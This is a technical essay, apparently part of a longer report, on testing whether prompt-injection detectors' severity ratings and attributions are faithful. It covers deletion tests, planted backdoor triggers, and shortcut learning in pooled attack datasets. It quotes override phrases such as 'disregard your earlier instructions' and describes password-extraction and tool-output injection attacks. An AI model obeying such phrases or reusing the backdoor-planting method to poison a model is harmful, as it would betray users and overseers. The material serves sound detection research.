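A developer can also train a model to output a severity level directly. Microsoft does this in a content filter whose neural classifiers grade hateful, sexual, violent and self-harm material separately as safe, low, medium or high. An earlier version returned the levels as numbers, which Microsoft's *Public Preview* lists as 0, 2, 4 and 6. One text can belong to several categories, such as sexual content and violence, according to Microsoft's *Harm categories in Azure AI Content Safety*. The filter doesn't look for attempts to hijack a model, so it is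 an example of the output format more than of threat detection.

For models that customers run from its catalogue, Microsoft sets the text filter to block medium and above by default. The filter can therefore let a mild insult through even when the classifier labels it an insult with complete confidence, which makes sense if the level measures how bad the content is. An operator who mistakes the level for the classifier's confidence might lower the threshold to catch doubtful cases and end up blocking mild ones. Converting the levels to a scale from 0 to 1 makes this mistake more likely, because a medium rating of 4 out of 6 becomes 0.67, which looks like a probability.

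A severity classifier's choice of level can also be uncertain. The classifier typically calculates a probability for each level and reports the most likely one. It might give one text a 0.99 probability of "high", and another 0.45 for "high", 0.40 for "safe" and the rest for the levels in between. Both texts get the label "high", although "safe" was almost as likely for the second.

The meaning of a severity rating depends on the labels in the detector's training data. *Defense of multimodal machine learning models via activation analysis*, a US patent document, describes a prompt-injection classifier that reads a language model's activations and can assign each prompt a "threat severity", such as malicious, suspicious, unknown or benign. These levels mostly express how sure the classifier is that the prompt is an attack, so an obvious prank would be rated higher than a well-disguised theft.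 The document also suggests outputting the type of attack instead, from which an analyst could learn more about the possible harm.

A trained severity output can also depend on different parts of the input than the threat score does. Suppose the toy detector gets a second head with weights (0, 1), trained to rate severity. For the toy email, the file request adds 1 point to this output, the footer adds 2, and the override phrase adds nothing. An alert that reads "Attempt to override instructions, severity high" would attach the rating to the one phrase that had no effect on it. The severity output needs a separate attribution to explain it.

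### What would make a severity rating faithful?

A signal is faithful if it is true of the detector, but this test applies only to some meanings of severity. A rating of contribution describes the detector, so it can be faithful or unfaithful. A rating of probability describes how the detector's scores relate to real traffic, so it should be tested for calibration. Harm and urgency depend on the attack and the system it targets, and a detector that only scores text calculates neither. A rating of either can be right or wrong, but it can't be a faithful account of the detector's reasoning, and it misleads readers who take it for one.

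Each label should therefore name its quantity and have a definition that someone could find to be false. The cut-offs below are examples, and an operator would choose others:

| Quantity | Possible meaning of "high" | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 70 to 90 percent of alerts with this label are real | Investigate a random sample of them from live traffic and count the real ones |
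| Harm | A successful attack on this system would cost at least $50,000 | Run the attack on an isolated copy of the system, record what it reaches, and estimate the cost |
| Contribution | Removing the named passage lowers the logit by at least 3 points | Remove the passage and score the text again |
| Urgency | Waiting an hour would add at least $1,000 to the expected loss | Compare past incidents with fast and slow responses, and confirm that no automatic block has already stopped the attack |

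Under these definitions, the toy email's footer has a high contribution and the override phrase does not, whatever the catalogue says about override attempts. With one attack per 1,000 messages and the calibration assumed earlier, the alert could read:

> The detector flagged a possible attempt to override instructions, which raised the score by 1 of 6 points compared with an empty message. The harm would be high if the attempt were real, but the chance that this message is an attack is 2 percent. Urgency is low because the mail filter has quarantined the message.

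This takes longer to read than "severity: critical", and an operator with thousands of alerts will still need one number to sort them by. Expected loss or urgency would be a reasonable choice, since both combine probability with harm in a stated way. A phrase's contribution to the score shouldn't affect the order, because a large contribution doesn't make the message more dangerous than its score already implies.

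## How can one test whether a signal is faithful?

One can check a rating of a passage's contribution to the score by removing the passage and scoring the text again. The same check works for a whole signal, because a signal attributes the score to something in the text. Researchers have turned this idea into several tests with formulas. Other tests alter the detector instead of the text, or use a detector for which the tester already knows what determines the score.

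### Remove the evidence, then keep only the evidence

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, proposed two measures that much later work has adopted. Let *f*(*x*) be the detector's probability for a text *x*, and let *r* be the evidence, meaning the passages that the signals point to. Then

comprehensiveness = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *r*)

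sufficiency = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*r* alone)

According to *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), faithful evidence has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Sufficiency measures how far the score falls when the detector sees only the evidence, so a low value means the evidence alone preserves most of the score.

The toy email's alert reported the override phrase and the file request and left out the footer, because the catalogue had no entry for it. The two measures give:

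| Evidence | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score of it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override phrase and file request (reported) | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| Footer (not reported) | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.22 |

Removing both reported phrases lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.73, which is still above the alert threshold of 0.5. Removing the footer, however, stops the alert. The signals describe the text accurately but do not adequately explain the score.

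ERASER also measures how well the evidence overlaps with passages that people have marked. A person marking the suspicious parts of the toy email would presumably choose the two attack phrases, so the signals would get a perfect overlap score. DeYoung and colleagues treat this overlap as a measure of plausibility, separate from faithfulness. The toy email shows why, since its signals are plausible but not faithful.

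Some versions of the test check whether the classifier's decision changes, rather than how much its probability changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives a point for comprehensiveness if removing the evidence changes the decision, and a point for sufficiency if the evidence alone preserves it. The reported phrases score 0 on both measures and the footer scores 1 on both. This version suits an analyst who wants to know why there is an alert, but it is crude, because evidence whose removal lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.51 earns no point for comprehensiveness if the decision stays the same.

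Neither comprehensiveness nor sufficiency is enough on its own. Suppose a message's only notable content is two mailing-list footers, and it has a logit of 5 and a probability of 0.99. Removing one footer leaves a probability of 0.73, so that footer's comprehensiveness is only 0.26, although either footer could trigger the alert by itself. Sufficiency can understate a passage's importance when the detector needs a combination of passages. If it reacts only when an instruction and a destination for the stolen file appear together, either passage alone gets a low score, even though both were necessary.

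A fair comparison between two explanations also has to give each the same number of words, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* does. Otherwise, a signal that quoted the whole email would get the best possible values, a comprehensiveness of 0.91 and a sufficiency of 0, even though the analyst would learn nothing from it.

### Does the evidence beat random words?

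A deletion curve extends the removal test to a whole ranking. The tester deletes the top-ranked piece of the text, then the top two, and so on, and scores the text each time. With *K* pieces, one number can summarise the curve:

average drop = (1/*K*) × Σ [ *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without the top *k* pieces) ], for *k* = 1 to *K*

The number means little without a comparison, because deleting almost anything may lower the score. *TabSHAP* (2026), which explains a language model that classifies records written out as text, compares its own ranking with one from a different model and with a random order. For the toy email, with the three phrases as the pieces, the curves are:

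| Order of deletion | Full email | One deleted | Two deleted | All deleted | Average drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footer first | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Random order, on average | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Reported phrases first | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.40 |

The reported phrases do worse than chance, but this result depends on what counts as a piece. In the earlier word-by-word breakdown, the two attack phrases had nine words totaling 2 points, and the footer had 40 words totaling 4 points. Deleting nine of these 49 words at random would lower the logit by 1.1 on average, so by this measure the nine reported words do much better than chance. Both results are correct, since the reported words matter more than average words but still don't account for the alert. A test of whether the signals explain the alert should remove all their evidence at once and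 check whether the alert remains.

A random choice of words can also score best because the test itself is flawed. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neural network that looks for security flaws in program code. The network rated one piece of code as vulnerable with a probability of 100 percent. Deleting the 20 percent of words that integrated gradients ranked highest lowered this probability by 72.39 percentage points, and deleting the plain gradient's top 20 percent lowered it by 72.33. Deleting 20 percent of the words at random lowered it by 88.13. A random choice explains nothing, so a test that ranks it first isn't measuring faithfulness. He and colleagues call this problem random dominance.

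### The detector may be reacting to a broken text

An email with every fifth word missing is unlike anything in the training data, so its score may change because the text is damaged rather than because evidence was removed. This problem, which also affects attributions by removal, is the main objection to every test that deletes words and the likely cause of random dominance.

He and colleagues checked for this in a standard set of small photographs, using a separate method that flags unfamiliar inputs. It flagged 10 percent of the original test images, 64 percent after they removed the most important parts of each image (as in a comprehensiveness test), and 99.99 percent when they kept only those parts on a black background (as in a sufficiency test). Sufficiency was therefore much more suspect than comprehensiveness in this data, though the percentages may differ for emails.

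He and colleagues found that random dominance was milder in text and security data than in images, but still visible in the two most complex datasets, one of Android malware and one of program code. They also found that damaging a malicious sample often makes it look normal, while damaging a normal one rarely makes it look malicious. This matters for any threat detector because deleting almost any part of an attack can lower the score, so a signal can get high comprehensiveness even if it doesn't give the actual reason for the detection.

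One remedy is to damage the text more gently. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, build on a method that keeps each word's vector with a probability equal to its attribution, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and otherwise sets the vector to zero. The soft versions of the two measures are

soft sufficiency = max(0, *D*₀ − *D*(kept)) / *D*₀

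soft comprehensiveness = *D*(removed) / *D*₀

where *D* is the distance between the model's original output and its output for the altered text. *D*₀ is that distance when all the vectors are zero. In the first formula the important words tend to survive, and in the second they tend to disappear. Unlike the hard version, high values are good for both.

Huang and Chan found a flaw in this method. A tool that gives every word an attribution of 0.9 doesn't distinguish between words, but its altered text keeps 90 percent of them, so its soft sufficiency looks excellent. They correct this by raising each attribution to a power *α*, chosen so that every tool keeps the same share of words on average. To keep half the words, the uninformative tool needs *α* ≈ 6.6, which turns each 0.9 into 0.5, the same as choosing words at random. They compared attribution methods this way on two families of language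 models, and no method had the best sufficiency throughout. The correction makes the comparison fairer but doesn't fully answer the objection, because most encoders never see a text with zeroed words in training either.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* deals with the objection by making it part of the definition. There, an attribution is faithful with respect to a stated family of edits if it meets two conditions. It must predict the effect of each edit to within a stated tolerance,

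| predicted change − observed change | ≤ *ξ*

and the model must have had such edits in its training. A developer could satisfy the second condition by training a detector on emails with random passages masked. For detectors that already exist, the condition mostly serves as a warning.

It also helps to choose edits that leave the text natural. An email without its footer is still an ordinary email, so the toy detector's score of 0.27 is hard to dismiss as a reaction to damaged text. Deleting "earlier" from the middle of a sentence is more likely to cause such damage. The tester can instead replace words, and Huang and Chan mention a method in which a second language model writes the replacements. These read naturally, but if the model replaces "disregard" with "ignore", the attack remains, and the tester could wrongly conclude that the word didn't matter.

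### An audit that obeys the rules of the network

Broken inputs are easier to study in intrusion detection, because network records follow rules that software can check. A record can't have TCP flags if the connection used another protocol, and its largest packet can't be smaller than its average packet. LIME and SHAP freely break these rules when they alter or combine records.

*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) considers two detectors that respond identically to every record that obeys the protocol rules. It proves that an explanation tool that queries the detectors only on such records must explain both in the same way, while a tool that also queries them on impossible records may explain them differently, even though no real connection could reveal a difference between them. A faithfulness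 test that uses impossible records may likewise give different results for the two detectors.

They then compared standard and rule-aware versions of four attribution methods on four intrusion datasets. They tested LIME with three types of classifier (a neural network, a random forest and boosted trees) on each dataset, for a total of 12 comparisons. The rule-aware LIME builds its altered records from values in the training data and repairs any that break the rules.

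In six of the 12 comparisons, repeated runs of standard LIME always listed the same top features. With the rule-aware version, the overlap between runs in those six fell to between 0.39 and 0.86, with a mean of 0.575. Overlap is the number of features that two lists share divided by the number of distinct features across both, so for lists of ten, 0.575 means that about seven features match. The perfect repeatability of standard LIME therefore depended on how it generated its altered records. But the rule-aware version changed both the sampling and the repair, and more varied sampling could reduce repeatability by itself. The lower overlap also doesn't show which version was closer to the truth.

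LIME's faithfulness score also changed sign in five of the 12 comparisons, including all four with the neural network. The score is the correlation between the attributions and the changes in output when average values replace the top-ranked features. For the neural network, LIME's mean score fell from 0.28 to −0.07, so features with larger attributions tended to have slightly smaller effects on the output. SHAP's mean barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.62. Integrated gradients fell from 0.57 to 0.43 and DeepLIFT rose from 0.51 to 0.54, so DeepLIFT moved ahead of integrated gradients.

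These scores have the weakness that the theorem describes. Replacing one field's value with an average can create an impossible record, and El-Mahmoud and colleagues leave measuring how often their faithfulness test does this to future work. They also lack the run-level records needed to estimate the uncertainty of their figures. The sign changes are good evidence that a faithfulness score can depend on technical choices that a reader never sees, but weaker evidence about which explanations are faithful.

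All four datasets are tables of named features, so the figures don't apply to emails. The theorem's logic still does, because two detectors could score every real email identically and still receive different signals if the explanation tool also tests them on garbled emails. The repair step doesn't carry over, because no program can check whether an email is possible in the way it can check that a maximum exceeds an average. A tester therefore has to settle for edits that leave a believable message, such as removing a whole sentence or swapping in a footer from another email.

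### Planting a known cause

Deletion tests are also hard to interpret because nobody knows the correct attributions for a real detector. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) points out that if attributions fail to predict the effects of edits, either the attributions are unfaithful or the test can't recognise faithful ones. The study tells these apart by using cases where the answer is known. It takes sentences with exactly one positive or negative word from a fixed list and deletes only that word. Deleting a positive word should lower the score for positive sentiment, and a test that misses even this effect is unreliable. The study excludes sentences with two such words because the remaining word would still carry sentiment.

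A tester can also train the detector to rely on a known pattern and check whether the signals report it. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* planted simple word patterns in the training data of text classifiers to determine the labels, then checked whether attribution methods ranked those patterns highest. Some of the most popular configurations did poorly even with simple patterns, while a method often considered too simplistic did remarkably well on BERT, a widely used encoder. To test a threat detector this way, one could add an invented phrase to many of the attack emails in its training data, confirm that the phrase raises the scores of new emails, and check whether the signals mention it.

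Because random dominance had made deletion tests unreliable, He et al. used planted causes instead. Two of their three tests use a backdoor, a trigger that a model is trained to associate with a chosen class. In movie reviews, the trigger was an added sentence, "I have watched this movie last year." In program code, it was a loop that never runs; in Android apps, 20 instructions that do nothing; and in PDF files, an unusual combination of four features. The backdoors worked on 98.5 to 100 percent of the samples with a trigger.

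One test saves copies of the model while it learns the backdoor. For each copy, it records the probability *P* of the chosen class and the share *S* of the trigger that the explanation lists among the most important features. Another test uses the finished model and inserts between 10 and 100 percent of the trigger. In both, a faithful explanation should point to the trigger more as the trigger's effect grows, so the result is the correlation between the two series:

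*ρ* = cov(*P*, *S*) / (*σ*ₚ *σ*ₛ)

The remaining test, which needs no backdoor, compares how much the model's training error changes between consecutive saved copies with how much the list of important features changes. None of the tests deletes anything, and the model has seen the trigger in training, so the inputs stay closer to familiar data.

Averaged over the three tests, integrated gradients scored 0.82 on movie reviews and 0.45 on program code, where it was the best method. He and colleagues count a correlation between 0.3 and 0.5 as small, so even the best method followed the code model's behaviour only loosely. The plain gradient did best on PDF malware, with 0.66, and integrated gradients did not do well there. On the reviews, apps and code, which are all sequences, methods that only query the model generally did worse than methods that use its gradients. If a detector's encoder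 sits behind an API, its owner has no gradients and can use only these generally weaker methods.

Trend tests use correlation, which ignores size, so an explanation whose coverage of the trigger rises from 1 to 10 percent can get a perfect score while mostly covering other things. The test without a backdoor shows only that explanations stabilize when the model does, and consistently wrong explanations could do the same. The tests can also give conflicting results. In two published illustrations with images, the plain gradient scored 0.979 on the test that follows a backdoor through training and −0.880 on the one that inserts part of the trigger.

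Planting a cause also changes the detector. A method that finds the planted phrase in the altered detector can find a short, strong, fixed pattern, but it may still miss the causes of the original detector's outputs, which may be spread over many words or depend on their combination. Failing the test is more informative than passing it, because a method that misses an obvious cause is unlikely to find a subtle one.

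### Randomising and retraining the detector

A cheap test can rule out the worst explanations. As He and colleagues describe it, Julius Adebayo and others proposed replacing a model's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and watching whether the explanations change. One way to measure this is

similarity = rank correlation between the attributions for the trained model and those for the randomised model

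An explanation that depends on what the model learned should change, so the similarity should drop towards 0.

Suppose random weights of (−1, 1) replace the toy detector's (1, 1). The override phrase now contributes −1 to the score, the file request 1 and the footer 0. A system that still reports "Attempt to override instructions, raised the score" is basing its explanation on the email rather than the detector's weights. Keyword lists would fail this test, as would a language model that explains alerts from the text alone. Passing proves little, because a tool that reversed the sign of every correct attribution would respond just as strongly to the new weights and still get nearly every attribution wrong.

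Retraining is a more expensive answer to the broken-input objection. The tester removes the supposedly important parts from all the training texts, trains a new detector on what remains, and measures

loss of accuracy = accuracy of the original detector − accuracy of the retrained detector

The new detector has learned from the edited texts, so they are no longer unfamiliar to it. But He and colleagues object that it can keep its accuracy by relying on weaker clues that remain. If a developer deleted every footer from the toy detector's training data, the new detector could learn to recognise the attack phrases and might do just as well. That would suggest that footers were unimportant, although they supplied 4 of the old detector's 6 points. Retraining measures how much the removed text was needed to solve the task with the available data, but an analyst reading an alert needs to know how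 much the detector that raised it relied on that text.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues mention that explanations can also undermine removal scores by encoding the answer. For example, if a tool always deleted the greeting from attacks and the signature from harmless emails, a retrained detector could tell the classes apart by which part was missing.

### Two methods that agree can both be wrong

Attribution methods often disagree, which makes it hard to replace these awkward tests by running two methods and trusting whatever they agree on. El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP on a single neural network for intrusion detection and found a rank correlation of −0.137, so features that one method ranked highly tended to rank slightly lower with the other. Across 66 pairs of configurations per dataset, some of which also involved different classifiers, the average correlation was between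 0.256 and 0.309. In an example from He and colleagues, three methods disagreed about one line of vulnerable code that copies text with the function "wcscpy". One counted the function's name as evidence of a flaw, another counted it as evidence against one, and the third gave it almost no weight.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong, for example when they use different baselines, and if one is wrong, the disagreement doesn't show which. Agreement is just as hard to interpret, because it can come from a shared assumption. If both methods compare the toy email with the harmless newsletter, both will report that the footer contributed nothing, even though deleting the footer removes the alert.

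The audit contains a probable example. The rule-aware versions of integrated gradients and DeepLIFT agreed very closely, with correlations above 0.91 on two datasets and 0.971 on a third. Both methods explained the same network and chose their baselines by the same rule, which El-Mahmoud and colleagues link to the agreement. Average agreement was also higher among the rule-aware methods (0.366) than among the standard ones (0.217). Obeying the rules may bring methods closer to the truth, or may only make them more alike.

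A simple model fitted to the detector, as in LIME, can mislead in the same way even when it closely matches the detector's scores. Potyka and colleagues imagine a credit model that gives low scores to everyone from one ethnic group, most of whom have low incomes. A simple model could predict those scores well from income alone, and its explanation would hide the bias. Similarly, if nearly all emails with a mailing-list footer also contain a link, a simple model could match the detector's scores on those emails but attribute them to the link, even if the detector is responding to the footer.

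Explanations can also be manipulated deliberately. Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (*Deceptive AI Explanations*, 2020) found in an experiment with 200 participants that altered explanations of a text classifier could fool people.

### What no attribution can settle

Better tests can't remove every limit, because a list of attributions leaves out most of what a detector does. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for methods that are complete and linear, which include SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its baseline output, and linear if it treats each feature separately whenever the model's output is a sum of separate effects.

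For example, a hypothetical detector might score emails using only their number of links. An email with ten links scores 1, and the baseline, with no links, scores 0. Completeness requires the link count's attribution to equal the difference, which is 1. The score might rise steadily from 0 to 1 as the number of links increases, so that deleting a link from the email lowers it. Or it might rise to 2 at five links and then fall to 1 at ten, so that deleting a link raises it. The attribution is the same in both cases, so you can't tell from it alone whether deleting a link would raise or lower the score.

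The theorem extends this to any two ways in which a model could behave near a given input, provided the class of models is moderately rich, as neural networks are. Suppose a user tries to work out from the attribution which behaviour the model has. Sensitivity is the guaranteed rate of recognising one behaviour, and specificity the guaranteed rate of recognising the other. Then

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

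and guessing at random already reaches 1.

This is the worst case over all models in the class, and the results for trained detectors might be better. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this possibility with neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They used attribution methods to infer whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on the images.

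The theorem concerns features that can vary by small amounts, such as the coordinates of an embedding. Bilodeau and colleagues expect it to extend to features with more than a few distinct values, such as the packet counts in a network record. A phrase that is either present or absent cannot vary by a small amount, so the theorem applies most directly to explanations of the classifier head and less to claims about deleting one phrase.

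Saying that a coordinate "raised the score" may have no fixed meaning. Potyka and colleagues consider a detector that flags values far from 0 in either direction, with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*²)). Increasing *x* from −0.5 to 0 lowers *p* from 0.56 to 0.50, but increasing it further to 1 raises *p* to 0.73, so no single plus or minus sign describes the coordinate's effect over the whole range.

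### Asking a narrower question

Bilodeau and colleagues don't conclude that explanation is hopeless. They recommend deciding exactly what the user needs to know and then running the model until the answer is clear. Suppose the question is whether a change of up to *δ* in one feature can move the output by at least *ε*, and the output never changes faster than *L* times the feature. With *n* runs at random points, a simple test never raises a false alarm and detects a sensitive model with a probability of at least

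1 − (1 − 2*ε* / (*L*·*δ*))ⁿ

For *ε* = 0.01, *δ* = 0.05 and *L* = 1, five runs give 92 percent. The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of features that can change together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs, which would take Reflex-Guard's encoder almost 12 minutes at 35 milliseconds per run.

Most questions about a signal take much less computation to answer. For example, checking whether there would still be an alert without a particular passage takes one extra run. A system could run this check on every alert and print the result, provided the edited message still reads like a real one.

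That check can show that a quoted passage raised the score, but not that the signal's label for the passage gives the reason. Deleting "disregard your earlier instructions" might lower the score because the detector was reacting to the commanding tone or the single word "disregard", rather than to the attempt to override instructions. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) describes the same difficulty with image classifiers, where hiding part of a picture can't separate "cat body" from "striped pattern" because both cover the same area. It adds that researchers still lack robust and widely accepted tests of faithfulness for explanations in words.

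With text, a tester can at least separate the name from the words by editing one and leaving the other:

| Edit | Expected result if the name is right |
|---|---|
| Express the override attempt in different words | The score stays about the same |
| Keep the words but quote them in a warning about phishing | The score falls |
| Keep the commanding tone but ask for something harmless | The score falls |

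If the score falls after the first edit but holds after the second, the detector is reacting to wording, and a more accurate name for the signal would be "contains phrases common in override attempts". One message isn't enough to show this, because each edit also changes other things about the text. A developer would have to repeat the edits on a few hundred messages for each catalogue entry. That is a lot of work, but it's only necessary when the detector or the catalogue changes, and it tests the part of the signal that analysts read first.

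## What happens when the detector has learned a shortcut?

The toy detector's mailing-list footer is an example of a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the threat. Real detectors can learn shortcuts too, because developers often train them on many pooled public datasets, and each has its own layout and conventions.

### Learning where a text came from

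The benchmark behind Fomin's flagged prompt combines 105,000 samples from 18 datasets, and 47 percent of the samples are malicious. Most of the tests merge two of the datasets, which leaves 17. Six of these contain only attacks, five contain only harmless text, and six contain both. A detector can therefore label every sample in 11 of the 17 correctly just by recognising which dataset it came from.

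Some of the datasets are easy to recognise. Mosscap contains attempts to extract a password, and all its prompts share one system message about a chatbot that must never reveal the word "LIGHTHOUSE". LLMail consists of attack emails, all laid out as a subject followed by a body. Fomin trained a classifier to identify which dataset a text came from. It was right 96.6 percent of the time using SAE features and 89.1 percent using raw activations, compared with 5.6 percent for guessing.

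This shows that information about the source is available to an attack detector, but not that the detector uses it. But training encourages the detector to use it, because training favours any pattern that predicts the label. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents to resist attacks, lists three such patterns in the data. Phrases like "ignore instructions" are much more common in attacks than in harmless text. Indirect injections tend to come at the end of the input, in tool output. Security-related tasks, such as checking permissions, are overrepresented in attack examples.

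It is hard to notice when a detector has learned to recognize the source of a prompt instead of the attack, because the marks of the source and the attack always occur together. Suppose a detector flags Mosscap prompts because of their system message. Each prompt is an attempt to extract a password, so the signal "attempt to extract a secret" is true of the text and the alert is correct. An analyst could check all 10,000 prompts without finding a mistake. The problem would show up only when a harmless user talked to a chatbot with a similar system message, or when the same attack arrived in a different format.

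### Testing on a dataset the detector has never seen

Ordinary cross-validation splits the pooled data into, say, five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this for each part. Every dataset appears in both training and testing, so a detector that recognises sources will do well. Fomin compared this with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which trains on all the datasets but one and tests on the one left out:

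| Language model read by the probe | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The paper reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 points between AUC in cross-validation and on new datasets, although the rounded figures for the smallest model imply 16.9. The Llama probe ranked an attack below a harmless text in about 4 of every 1,000 pairs in cross-validation, but in 88 of every 1,000 on a new dataset. Setting aside a test set in advance doesn't help if it comes from the same sources as the training data, and the Llama probe reached an AUC of 0.997 on such test sets.

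The drop in accuracy varies greatly between datasets. On jayavibhav, where about half the examples are attacks, accuracy was 94.5 percent on the official test set and 69.1 percent when the whole dataset was left out of training. On safeguard, the figures were 97.9 and 96.7 percent. The two figures for each dataset come from different samples, but that is unlikely to explain the 25-point drop on jayavibhav.

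Shortcuts may not explain the whole gap either, because a new dataset can contain a new kind of attack that a detector might miss even if it had learned no shortcuts. InjecAgent's attacks, for example, are instructions hidden in the results that tools return. When InjecAgent was left out of training, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9 percent of its attacks and the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

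The pooled AUC also combines scores from separately trained classifiers, whose scales can differ. Fomin found that the best threshold for a left-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. Pooling such scores can lower the AUC, but it can't be the only cause of the low value, because the AUC within a single left-out dataset was as low as 0.655. The range of thresholds is also a problem for severity ratings. If a label such as "high" depends on bands of the score, it can mean different things for texts from different sources.

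Leaving a dataset out is also a less strict test if the datasets overlap. An audit of the benchmark found that 10.5 percent of the texts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless prompts. *Confidently Wrong* mentions another evaluation, Gate AI, which removes such duplicates before leaving out one dataset at a time.

### Which features depend on one dataset?

Leave-one-dataset-out testing also produces a set of weights for each dataset left out, and these show which features the classifier uses only because of one dataset. Fomin summarises this as a feature's retention:

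*r*ⱼ = minimum over all datasets *i* of ( *w*ⱼ without dataset *i* / *w*ⱼ with all the data )

If the footer feature has a weight of 4 with all the data and 0.4 without one dataset, its retention is at most 0.1. A retention near 1 means that no single dataset matters much to the feature's weight. A negative retention means that the weight changed sign when some dataset was left out, so a feature that had counted as evidence of an attack became evidence that the text was harmless, or the reverse.

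Fomin classes a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this standard, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama (28 percent) are shortcuts, as are 22 of 50 on Gemma (44 percent). The Llama share falls to 14 percent with a cut-off of 0.3 and rises to 56 percent with 0.7. It also changes with the number of features examined, from 25 percent of the top 20 to 43 percent of the top 200. The 28 percent figure therefore reasonably describes one setting, but it doesn't measure how much of the detector is wrong.

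Some independent evidence supports the measure. Features with low retention also separated attacks from harmless text less well, and how often they were active in attacks varied more between datasets. But six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama would have passed a simple check that a feature is active at least 1.5 times as often in attacks as in harmless text. One of those six kept only 3 percent of its weight when the jayavibhav dataset was left out.

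Retention can be misleadingly high or low. If the attack emails in two datasets have footers, then when one dataset is left out, the detector can still learn the same shortcut from the other, so the footer feature's retention stays high. Fomin acknowledges the general problem that the test understates the gap when datasets share a methodology.

The opposite mistake can happen when two features mean nearly the same thing. Suppose two features both respond to override phrases, with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and leaving out one dataset swaps the weights. An override phrase that activates both still adds 1 to the logit. But the first feature has a retention of 0.25, so it counts as a shortcut even though the detector's use of override phrases hasn't changed.

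### Multiplying each reason by its retention

An analyst who sees an alert wants reasons that aren't accidents of one training dataset. Fomin's remedy is to multiply each feature's contribution by its retention:

weighted contribution = *z*ⱼ × *w*ⱼ × *r*ⱼ

where *z*ⱼ is the feature's activation. On 1,000 samples, this changed the list of the top 20 features for 98.1 percent. The features that dropped out had an average retention of 0.265, and the ones that replaced them had 0.990. This is less impressive than it looks, because a formula that multiplies by retention will favour features with high retention whether or not they are better reasons. Nobody has yet tested whether people find the new lists more useful, which the paper leaves to future work.

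The ordinary contributions and the bias add up to the classifier's logit, but the weighted contributions don't. The toy email shows what can go wrong. Suppose its three phrases are features, and only the footer's weight depends on a single dataset:

| Feature | Contribution | Retention | Weighted contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override phrase | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| File request | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
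| Footer | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Total | 6 | | 2.2 |
| Total plus the bias of −3 | 3 | | −0.8 |

The weighted total gives a logit of −0.8 (a probability of 0.31) instead of 3, which wouldn't raise an alert. The footer has moved from first place to last, so a system that prints the top two reasons will now show the override phrase and the file request. The remedy has made the explanation more plausible but less faithful, because the deployed detector still uses its original weights. Deleting the footer still removes the alert, while deleting the two printed reasons doesn't.

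The effect is worse for a false alarm. Suppose a harmless newsletter has a footer and also invites readers to send photos to the editor, which activates the file-request feature at half strength. The file request contributes 0.5 points and the footer 4, so the logit is 1.5 and the probability 0.82. Weighting changes these contributions to 0.45 for the file request and 0.4 for the footer, so the top signal becomes "request to send a file to an outside address", which an analyst might well believe. The footer, the only signal that could have led somebody to fix the detector, now ranks second. Yet removing the footer would lower the probability to 0.08, while removing the invitation would lower it only to 0.73.

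Negative retention could reverse a signal's direction, making a feature that raised the score appear to have lowered it. Fomin writes that retention is limited to values between 0 and 2, which would prevent this, but also reports negative values for 21 of the top 200 features. If the limit does apply, those features disappear from the explanation.

The weighted list is still useful, though. An analyst reading the toy email mostly wants to know whether it is an attack, and the override phrase and the file request are much better evidence of that than the footer. They should also remain good evidence on data from other sources, so a developer can use the list to guess which kinds of alert will stay reliable when traffic changes. The list is misleading only when an alert presents it as the reason for the score.

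An alert could avoid this by keeping the two numbers apart:

> The footer added 4 of the 6 points to the score, but it may not help identify threats in new data. Its weight fell by 90 percent when one dataset was left out of training.

This is faithful and also warns the analyst. Alternatively, a developer could build the retention values into the classifier's weights, so that the weighted contributions became the classifier's actual contributions. The result would be a new detector that needs a new bias and its own accuracy tests.

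### Reasons from a second classifier

A further gap in Fomin's study is that the signals don't come from the main detector. The AUCs of 0.996 and 0.912 are for the probe on Llama's raw activations, while the retention values are for a second classifier, which reads SAE features. Zenity Labs' *Looking Inside*, a post from Fomin's employer, says the second classifier can run alongside the main one and supply the reasons. If the main classifier raises the alert, those reasons describe how a different classifier scored the same prompt. The two may often rely on similar information, but neither the contributions nor the retention values can show that they do.

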